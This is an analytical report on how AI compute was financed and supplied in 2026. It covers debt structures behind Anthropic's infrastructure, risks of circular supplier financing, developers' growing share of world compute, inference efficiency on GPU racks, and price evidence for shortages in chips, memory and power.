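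Bonds are the most visible source of funding. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. If these sales doubled every year while other companies' sales stayed level, the hyperscalers' share would pass a quarter in 2028. Many investors limit how much they lend to one industry, so the hyperscalers would probably have to offer higher interest rates before then.

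Much of the borrowing does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. Instead, a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, borrows money to build a data centre or buy chips, then leases them to the user. The Bank of England put hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that the figure includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The companies will not have to pay all of this soon, and may never have to pay some of it, because lease payments are spread over years and a guarantee costs nothing unless someone defaults.

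AI developers have also turned to the stock market. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling 980 million shares, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The previous IPO record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic priced the shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). At $50 billion per gigawatt, the $81 billion would pay for only about 1.6 gigawatts.

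### How Anthropic financed $50 billion of infrastructure

In an August 2026 case study, Epoch AI examined whether a lack of money will soon limit the compute available to leading developers. Anthropic is a good test because it planned to spend far more than it earned. It announced a $50 billion investment in US infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (its current rate of revenue projected over a year) was under $9 billion. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan. Lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

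Most of the debt pays for over a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A special purpose vehicle borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo. It buys the chips in their server racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. The chip company Broadcom, which benefits when customers deploy more TPUs, guarantees most of the debt.

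Another $15.2 billion pays for building five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack will rent them from the owners and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Protection for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, tranche A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Repaid before B; Broadcom guarantee |
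| Chips, tranche A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B; Broadcom guarantee |
| Chips, tranche B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last; no guarantee |
| Five data centres | $15.2 billion | 7.75% at one site, Lake Mariner | Partial support from Google |

Epoch AI puts most weight on tranche B. Investors in that tranche lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee from Broadcom, relying on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks, so at least some lenders would take the risk directly. The guarantee made a much larger loan possible at a lower rate. The rate on tranche A2 is 2.75 percentage points below the rate on B, which saves up to $660 million a year on A2. Part of the difference is because A2 lenders are repaid first, so the guarantee itself saves less than that.

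Epoch AI argues that this financing method can grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, which makes its promises to pay more credible. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for AI developers in the same way by 2028. Each loan that performs well would give new lenders a track record to assess. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term.

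That conclusion is well supported for the near term. The longer-term argument is weaker because it generalizes from one successful case. Lenders were right about Anthropic's growth, but a company with stalled revenue would have been a harder test. Guarantees may also be difficult to expand. Broadcom's maximum exposure is $29 billion for a little over one gigawatt. At the same ratio, 20 gigawatts would need guarantees of up to $580 billion. The total would be smaller if developers repaid early loans before taking out later ones, or if lenders accepted less protection. Otherwise, growth would use up suppliers' capacity to guarantee debt, as it does other reserves.

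### When suppliers finance their own customers

Finance is circular when a supplier lends to its own customers or guarantees their debts. This can be sensible because a supplier often understands the equipment better than a bank does. But if a customer can't pay, the supplier loses sales and takes a loss on the debt at the same time.

Suppose Anthropic defaulted soon after the vehicle had borrowed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders (A1 and A2), who are owed $30 billion, would receive the $15 billion from the sale. Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion, and the B investors would lose everything. The senior lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom could not pay. A default is most likely when demand for AI is weak, which is also when used racks would sell for least.

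Other suppliers and customers have made similar arrangements. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer of Lake Mariner, in return for its support. If demand for AI fell sharply, Google could sell fewer TPUs, owe rent on unused buildings and hold rights to shares that had lost value. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes industry discussion of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix giving financial support to AI customers, which would protect future orders but expose the two companies to their customers' investment risks.

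In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that growing links between companies and lenders make trouble more likely to spread, and that several weaknesses could cause damage at once. The Bank also thinks AI's demand for capital may be raising interest rates worldwide. If so, extra borrowing makes all borrowing more expensive, much as extra demand for memory raises the price of memory.

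The Bank's warning and Epoch AI's conclusion can both be true, because Epoch AI considered whether developers can raise money now and the Bank considered what would happen if investors lost that money. The guarantees that make loans easy to get also spread the losses if the loans fail. The Bank reported that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

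### Whether capital is already the first limit

Some cloud operators believe capital already limits growth. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a partner-content article on The Information, presents the views of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, three "neoclouds" that rent out AI chips. It cites an estimate that the data centres the world could need by 2030 would cost nearly $7 trillion. The executives say lenders worry that chips lose their value within about six years and that a few very large customers account for most of the demand.

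All three companies depend on raising money, so they have an interest in persuading investors that capital is scarce. The executives' remarks are also milder than the headline. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said capital markets "will always have money" for projects with contracts from creditworthy customers. Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, suggested the difficulty could be mainly "choreography", because customers want capacity sooner than anyone can build a data centre.

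Their claim has become more accurate for weaker borrowers. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to make large concessions to investors in September 2026. In November the data-centre operator QTS cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million (Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), citing Bloomberg). Some investors wanted a higher interest rate, and others had already lent to QTS several times. QTS could have raised the full amount by offering a higher rate, but its owner, Blackstone, preferred to borrow less.

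Money can therefore be the binding constraint for a small cloud company while Anthropic raises $81 billion. This need not reduce total compute much, because a stronger company can buy the chips a weaker one can't afford. Unfinished sites are harder to transfer, so some of their capacity would arrive late.

### The revenue that lenders are counting on

A loan of D dollars that the borrower repays in equal annual instalments over n years, at interest rate r, costs

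D · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

a year. Anthropic's chip debt carries interest of about 6 percent on average, so repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $8.2 billion a year. If the data-centre debt runs for ten years at the Lake Mariner rate, it adds $2.2 billion. The total of $10.4 billion is more than Anthropic's whole annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but only 22 percent of its revenue in May 2026. The lenders were betting on growth, and it came within months.

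The next stage needs much more revenue. On the same terms, a gigawatt of chips and buildings costs about $10 billion a year, so the 20 gigawatts that Broadcom and its partners want to finance would cost nearly $200 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May and OpenAI's in February added up to about $72 billion. If developers spent half of their revenue on these payments, they would need about $390 billion of revenue a year. To reach that by the end of 2028, their revenue would have to nearly double every year.

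That is much slower than Anthropic's fivefold growth in the first five months of 2026. But developers have to sustain the growth while also paying for staff, electricity and earlier computing contracts. Other AI developers would share the cost of the 20 gigawatts, which lowers the requirement for these two.

Forecasts for the whole industry imply a similar pace. The $7 trillion estimate is based on data-centre demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $1.5 trillion a year on Anthropic's terms. Hyperscalers can pay part of that from advertising, ordinary cloud services and other businesses, but would be more willing to do so for a few bad years than indefinitely.

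Slower revenue growth could also cause trouble, even if revenue keeps rising every year. Lenders approve today's projects based on the revenue they expect in two or three years. If they cut their growth forecast from 100% a year to 50% a year, expected revenue after three years falls from 8 times the current level to 3.4 times. Developers would then have contracted for far more compute than they could afford.

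### How a loss of confidence could stop spending on every input

The stock market gave a small demonstration on November 5, 2026. Democratic victories in the US midterm elections led investors to fear restrictions on data-centre construction, and the shares of companies along the whole supply chain fell together. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) gives these one-day falls:

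| Part of the supply chain | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor index | 12% |
| Nvidia (chips) | 9% |
| CoreWeave and Nebius (cloud) | 10% and 15% |
| Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN (data centres) | more than 14% each |
| GE Vernova (turbines) | 7.4% |
| Constellation Energy (power) | 2.5% |

Investors that day were responding to a possible limit on construction, not to an input that had already run out. In The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity additions expected in 2028. A possible limit on one input, data-centre sites, thus reduced the value of companies that supply all the others.

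Lower share prices make it harder to raise money for construction, but they do not stop it by themselves. *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off* (Mark, 2026) reports that AirTrunk, Firmus and SB Energy, three companies linked to data centres, had already paused or withdrawn plans to list shares in October. If the fall continued, lenders would ask for more collateral or higher interest, and suppliers would become less willing to guarantee their customers' debts. Developers would then cancel orders for chips, generators and buildings together, because none is much use without the others.

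If outside investors provided half of a $1 trillion annual budget and withdrew completely, spending would fall by half. By the supply formula, companies would get 41 percent less of an input with a supply elasticity of 3, and 21 percent less of one with an elasticity of 0.5, because falling prices would make up for part of the lost budget. Existing chips would keep running and total compute would still rise, but companies would add less of every input at once. Projects whose lenders had already committed the money might continue for a year or more.

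In such a joint slowdown, the physical reserves would recover. Factories would have spare capacity, turbine buyers would give up their delivery slots, and phone makers could get wafers again. Someone looking only at compute could easily mistake the slowdown for hidden depletion. The two causes can also combine, because each physical shortage makes substitutes more expensive, so developers have to borrow more.

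November's evidence suggests that investors' confidence was fragile but had not collapsed. Anthropic completed its record share sale in a week when Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion in value, part of which they later recovered. The sale shows that investors would still put very large sums into a leading developer. It is weaker evidence about whether they would keep lending to the smaller companies that build and run many of the data centres.

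A loss of investor confidence could also hold back compute long after investors returned. The memory makers' cuts after 2023 were still causing shortages three years later. If a funding crisis in 2027 led chip makers to cancel factories due to open in 2029, developers would be able to buy very little extra compute that year, even with plenty of money.

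## Efficiency gains and a rising share of existing compute

Chip factories take years to expand, but a leading AI developer can grow without waiting for them by taking a larger share of existing chips or getting more output from each chip.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

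| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 12 to 16 million were running at the time, so the five developers used 38 to 51 percent of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

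In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute. The later medians for the two companies, added together, equal 18 percent if the total is 16 million, or 24 percent if it is 12 million.

Anthropic's figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests it had less than that. If it also had 42 percent as much compute, the two companies would account for about 15 percent of the larger total.

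### How long the share can keep rising

OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration, Josh You assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's stock and keep growing fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their combined share then rises by a third each year, reaching 40 percent after about two and a half years and roughly 80 percent within five.

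Later figures suggest that the share could rise faster. The Epoch AI estimates show the two companies' computing power growing almost fivefold in a year, from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 2.9 million at the end of 2025. That growth may be too high, since the 2024 estimate for Anthropic is based on its spending and the 2025 estimate on its power capacity. World supply may also be growing more slowly than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

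| Annual growth of the two developers | Annual growth of world compute | Time from 20 to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 4.8 years |
| 4.9 times | 3 times | 2.8 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 7.6 years |

OpenAI and Anthropic may never reach 80 percent. Cloud companies have committed much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business that brings in over $200 billion a year. If the two companies could take at most 60 percent, the figure in the first row would fall to 3.8 years and the figure in the third to 2.3.

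Once their share stops rising, the two developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply, so it can keep growing fourfold only if that supply does too.

Fourfold annual growth in new compute would be extremely expensive. In 2025, spending by the largest cloud companies rose about 70 percent and the amount of new compute rose 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. With the same improvement every year, spending would still have to grow 2.5-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, AI capex would reach $2.5 trillion in 2028 and over $6 trillion in 2029, or about 6 percent of today's world economy. Josh You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

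He still doesn't expect a sudden "wall", because chips last for years and new ones keep improving. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled to 100 units, 67 of them new, and spending then stays flat while each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year. The next three years add 87, 113 and 147 units. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock keeps growing, but the rate falls to 87 percent, then 60, then 49. Developers could also keep improving their models with a fixed amount of compute.

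### Renting chips that already run

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX, which now owns both data centres, stated in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so within about two months Anthropic gained compute equal to almost a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, all from existing chips.

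The deal raised Anthropic's share but not the combined share of the five leading developers, because SpaceXAI lost what Anthropic gained. The deal may also be temporary, since either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic can afford to outbid others for compute. *Claude's growth surges, but US$895 billion compute burden clouds Anthropic IPO* (Yu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, nearly twelve times what it was a year earlier. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

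However, most of Anthropic's later growth depends on new capacity. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by June 30 the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's expected capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. Capacity would grow 3.6-fold in 2026, 1.9-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028.

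Even if computing hardware becomes 33 to 52 percent more efficient each year, as EPRI expects, Anthropic's compute would grow less than threefold in 2027 and less than two and a half times in 2028. New contracts could raise those figures, but under the contracts signed so far, its compute growth will slow before it runs out of other companies' chips to rent.

### Why chips sit partly idle

The second way to grow is to produce more tokens with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. A typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

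A model handles a request in two stages, called prefill and decoding. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each in a cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and the user's cache from memory again.

Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that the slower of the two sets the total time:

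t = max(t_compute, t_memory)

The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one full read takes about 0.87 milliseconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 reads, or 869 milliseconds with a little extra for prefill. All the users in a batch share these reads. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic for the cache and 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. A batch of B users therefore takes

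t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Calculation | Memory traffic | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 1,500 | 2,250 ms | 1,619 ms | 667,000 |

Processor speed and memory bandwidth are another case of fixed proportions. With 100 users, the processors are idle more than four-fifths of the time, so faster processors would not increase output. Beyond 869 users, extra memory bandwidth would not increase output either.

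Real racks are slower. When Epoch AI compared the model with 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated calculating speed and only 30 percent of their rated bandwidth. Those losses and some fixed delays lower the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

### Exchanging one hardware resource for another

Many efficiency techniques work by using resources that would otherwise be idle. The simplest is to start reading the next batch's input while the current batch is decoding. The table already assumes this overlap. Without it, a batch of 869 users would take about 2,170 milliseconds instead of 1,304, so overlapping raises output by two-thirds on the same hardware.

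Speculative decoding uses spare calculation to save memory traffic. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. If it accepts three, the chips have read the parameters once instead of three times. Wrong guesses waste calculation, but this doesn't reduce output if the processors would otherwise have been idle. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples decoding speed for a given batch but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill. It stops helping once calculation becomes the bottleneck.

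Compressed attention involves a similar trade-off. A model uses a calculation called attention to relate each new token to everything before it, and the cache used for this calculation grows with the length of the text. Kimi K2.6 compresses this cache so there is less data to move, but attention then takes three to four times as much calculation during decoding.

Lower-precision arithmetic reduces both memory use and computing time but loses some accuracy. A parameter stored in 4 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 8, so chips can read the model in half the time, and chips built for 4-bit arithmetic also do more operations per second. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, warns that the gain appears only if the chip and the software both support the format and the model remains accurate enough at lower precision. Developers cannot repeat this saving many times because few bits are left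 to remove.

The best mix of hardware depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (January 2026) finds that AI agent workloads vary widely in how much calculation they need for each unit of memory.

Some gains credited to better chips come from giving them more of a scarce component. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two generations of Nvidia racks. The newer one does 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, has the same memory bandwidth and costs 20 percent more per hour. Based on those specifications, it should deliver at most 1.25 times the performance per dollar, but the best measured result was 2.31 times. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the newer rack's larger memory, which lets it divide up a large model in ways the older one cannot. By Epoch AI's figures, the newer rack has 54 percent more high-bandwidth memory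 (HBM), which was already scarce.

The same generation of chips saves a lot of power. Forkast reports a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis in which GB300 racks ran about 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as the H200, the previous generation. Therefore, for this kind of work, efficiency relieves the power shortage much more than the memory shortage.

### Two estimates of growing inference capacity

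In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing only 3.4-fold a year.

In the May estimate, calculating speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Because the slower of the two limits growth in the long run, capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. That is close to the long-run trend in compute, which Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

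According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the November estimate uses a broader index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. The estimate also covers a single year, in which compute grew more slowly than the trend. Agents work with very long texts, so they depend more on memory and connections than short chats do. The two estimates are therefore compatible if those resources were limiting agents and improved faster than calculating speed. The 4.6-fold increase exceeds even the 4.1-fold growth in bandwidth, so larger memories or better connections probably account for some of it, as they did in the SemiAnalysis comparison.

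If so, the gain will end once memory and connections stop being the bottleneck, and capacity will again grow at about the same rate as compute.

### Whether these gains hide a shortage

A larger share of existing compute fits the definition of a reserve because OpenAI or Anthropic can take over each percentage point only once. In Josh You's illustration, the developers' fourfold growth combines threefold growth in world supply with a 1.33-fold rise in their share. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add up, the rising share accounts for about a fifth of the growth. If world supply grew only 2.5-fold and the developers' compute still grew fourfold, the rising share would account for about a third.

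A better method of running models does not get used up. Once engineers work out how to overlap prefill with decoding, every chip can produce more for as long as it lasts. An efficiency gain is therefore more like new supply, except where it depends on extra HBM.

If a developer's compute grows fourfold in a year and its chips do 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of compute, it can serve about seven times as much work as the year before. If its share of world compute then stops rising, its compute grows only as fast as the world's, 2.6-fold a year. Growth in the work it can serve then slows markedly from that very high rate, to 4.6-fold a year.

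AI has grown before by taking over existing manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. AI companies later took wafers from phone makers. Leading developers can also take a larger share of existing compute, so for a few years their growth can reflect both sources.

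Very little of this is hidden, though, because analysts regularly update public estimates of the world's total compute. Someone who followed only OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute would overestimate how fast that total is growing.

### Whether efficiency raises demand

More efficient chips need not relieve a shortage. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheaper and people found more uses for it. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor e, the price of a token falls in proportion, and users buy d percent more tokens when the price falls by 1 percent. The hardware they need then changes by a factor of

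e^(d − 1)

If efficiency doubles and d is 1.5, users need 41 percent more hardware. If d is 0.5, they need 29 percent less.

Nobody has a good estimate of d for AI, but the growth in spending suggests that it could be above one. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Customers therefore spent far more in total while any given ability became cheaper. But better models also attract customers whatever the price, so these figures cannot separate the effect of lower prices from that of better models.

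In its May analysis, Epoch AI compared demand for tokens with supply. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers were both growing about tenfold a year, while inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably close, especially for agents working with long texts.

The timing depends heavily on which figures one compares. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with short inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with inputs of 25,000, and only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Providers worldwide processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including input, which is about 570 million output tokens at eight input tokens for each output token. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as those at Meta or Apple, demand would be an estimated 200 million to 4 billion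 output tokens a second.

| Demand (output tokens per second) | Supply, by length of input | When demand exceeds supply, if both trends continue |
|---|---|---|
| All providers: 570 million | 8,000 tokens: 20 billion | 3.3 years |
| Engineers, low: 200 million | 25,000 tokens: 6 billion | 3.2 years |
| Engineers, high: 4 billion | 25,000 tokens: 6 billion | 5 months |
| Engineers, high: 4 billion | 128,000 tokens: 500 million | Already eight times too high |

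The high estimate for engineers is generous because it starts from reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. That is a limit rather than an average, and most employers could not pay that much. The supply figures understate the total because they cover only about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, but they overstate how much of that share serves users because they count all of its chips, including the many that developers need for research.

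The tenfold growth in tokens cannot by itself establish a shortage, because it counts only tokens that providers actually processed, which means supply also grew tenfold. Providers could have achieved this by using smaller models, improving their software or devoting more of their chips to customers. If the computation needed for an average token fell by two-thirds in a year, ten times as many tokens would need only 3.3 times as much compute, almost exactly the growth that Epoch AI estimates. Better evidence of a shortage would come from rental prices, or from customers who wanted more than they could get.

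### Usage limits in 2026

Customers did run into limits. By May, Anthropic had lowered subscribers' usage limits at peak hours and was encouraging them to work at other times. After releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI lifted the five-hour limits on its coding agent, Codex, and on ChatGPT Work, a tool for longer office tasks. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Bad news* that the company restored them for ChatGPT Plus subscribers on August 25 to help manage its computing resources. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan were exempt.

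In November, OpenAI told Codex users that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests. After the correction, users reached their limits sooner at the same price (Gupta (2026), *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*). For December, OpenAI planned a single allowance for ChatGPT, Work and Codex, measured in tokens instead of messages (Keverenge (2026), *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). Quick chats would not count towards it.

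Peak-hour and five-hour limits suggest that capacity was short at busy times. Computing time left unused at night can't be saved for the next afternoon, so spreading out demand lets the same chips serve more people. The changes in November and December are weaker evidence of a shortage. Flat-fee subscribers have no reason to save tokens, so a provider needs some limit even when it has plenty of chips, and counting tokens ties that limit more closely to its costs.

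The limits also depend on how developers divide their compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Moving a tenth of the total from research to customers would have raised its capacity to serve them by at least 30 percent. Anthropic limited its subscribers' usage instead, which suggests that it valued the extra research more than the extra use.

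## What prices show

Total compute can keep growing while one of its inputs runs short, but the shortage should still push that input's price above its cost of production.

The two explanations for compute's smooth growth therefore predict different price patterns. Under ordinary substitution, the price of one input rises until new supply or a substitute arrives, then falls before or while the price of the next input rises. If developers are running down several reserves together, several prices should rise and stay high at the same time.

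### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The H100 rents below are midpoints of the one-year contract ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, except the last, which comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a later year. Its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists the results in dollars per megawatt per day. Large buyers agree on memory contract prices with manufacturers, mostly each quarter for ordinary memory (DRAM) and each year for HBM.

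| | 2023–24 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 rent per hour | $3.05, falling to $2.00 | $1.95, falling to $1.70 in October | $2.40 in April | $2.74 in October (different index) |
| Ordinary memory | Glut in 2023 | Down in Q1, up 45–50% in Q4 | Up 90–95% in Q1 | Up 13–18% in Q3 and 10–15% in Q4 |
| HBM | – | 4–5 times the price of server memory, then narrowing | Less revenue per wafer than server memory | Forecast of $3–5.50 per gigabit for 2027 |
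| PJM capacity | $29, then $270 | $329, then $333 | No auction | $325 |

Most of the quarterly memory figures are TrendForce forecasts, which can be far off. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast price increase for the fourth quarter from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. A month later the forecast was 45–50 percent, according to SemiMedia's *Q4 DRAM pricing outlook* (2025).

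Until late 2025, prices seem to show ordinary substitution. H100 rents fell by 44 percent from early 2023 to October 2025, while PJM's capacity price rose more than elevenfold. Memory was oversupplied when H100s were most expensive. But in early 2026, H100 rents and memory prices rose together, and PJM's capacity price was already at its legal maximum.

Gas turbine prices and borrowing costs are harder to track because buyers and lenders negotiate them deal by deal. A combined-cycle plant cost about $1,500 per kilowatt in late 2025. But a turbine maker with a waiting list of several years is charging less than some customers would pay for earlier delivery, so the wait is probably a better measure of the shortage than the price.

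The known interest rates, such as the 7.75 percent on one data centre for Anthropic, come from deals too few and too different to establish a trend. A Samsung executive quoted by 권 (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* said smaller AI cloud companies make up only about 8 percent of the market, so their funding problems were unlikely to threaten AI's overall growth. Samsung sells memory to that market and has an interest in calming investors.

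### Why an old chip became more expensive

The rent of an AI chip would normally fall as the chip ages. If a new chip rents for p dollars an hour and does m times as much work, no customer should pay more than p/m an hour for the old one. Patel estimates that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50 to 100 percent. At that rate, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should have rented for about $1 in 2026, once its successor, Blackwell, was widely available. It should rent for about $0.70 after Rubin arrives in large numbers in 2027. Both rents are below the H100's full cost of $1.40 an hour, but an owner who had already paid for the chip would still accept them if they covered power and upkeep.

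The p/m limit holds only if customers can get the new chip. When newer chips are sold out, the rent of an H100 depends on what a customer can earn with it, and better models had raised that amount. Patel observes that GPT-5.4 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-4 did, so the same H100 produces more and better tokens. He knew of AI developers signing two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. If an H100 would rent for $1 an hour with unlimited new chips, scarcity accounted for more than half of the $2.40.

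SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 rental contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand from AI agents and from image and video generation was one cause, and a memory shortage was another. Contract prices for DDR5, the current standard type of ordinary memory, were heading for about five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left customers competing for the chips already running. Because the memory shortage caused part of the increase in H100 rents, the two price rises are not independent evidence that chips and memory were both scarce.

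Demand did not spread to every old chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) shows that the median advertised price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. These medians depend on which chips companies listed each month. Still, if customers had been desperate for any computing power, the oldest chips should have become more expensive too.

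Advertised prices can also stay flat during a shortage. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines many kinds of rental price, was $2.80 in both November 2025 and March 2026, although one-year contract prices rose by almost 40 percent over that period. Companies that rent out chips on demand usually keep the price fixed and let customers fill the available capacity. By February, on-demand H100s were sold out.

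Long contracts also hide scarcity, because they keep the average rent close to old prices. Patel says that more than 98 percent of CoreWeave's computing capacity is on contracts longer than three years. Suppose 90 percent of chips stay on old contracts at $2.00 and the other 10 percent move to new ones at $2.40. The average rent rises by only 2 percent, although anyone who needs another chip pays 20 percent more.

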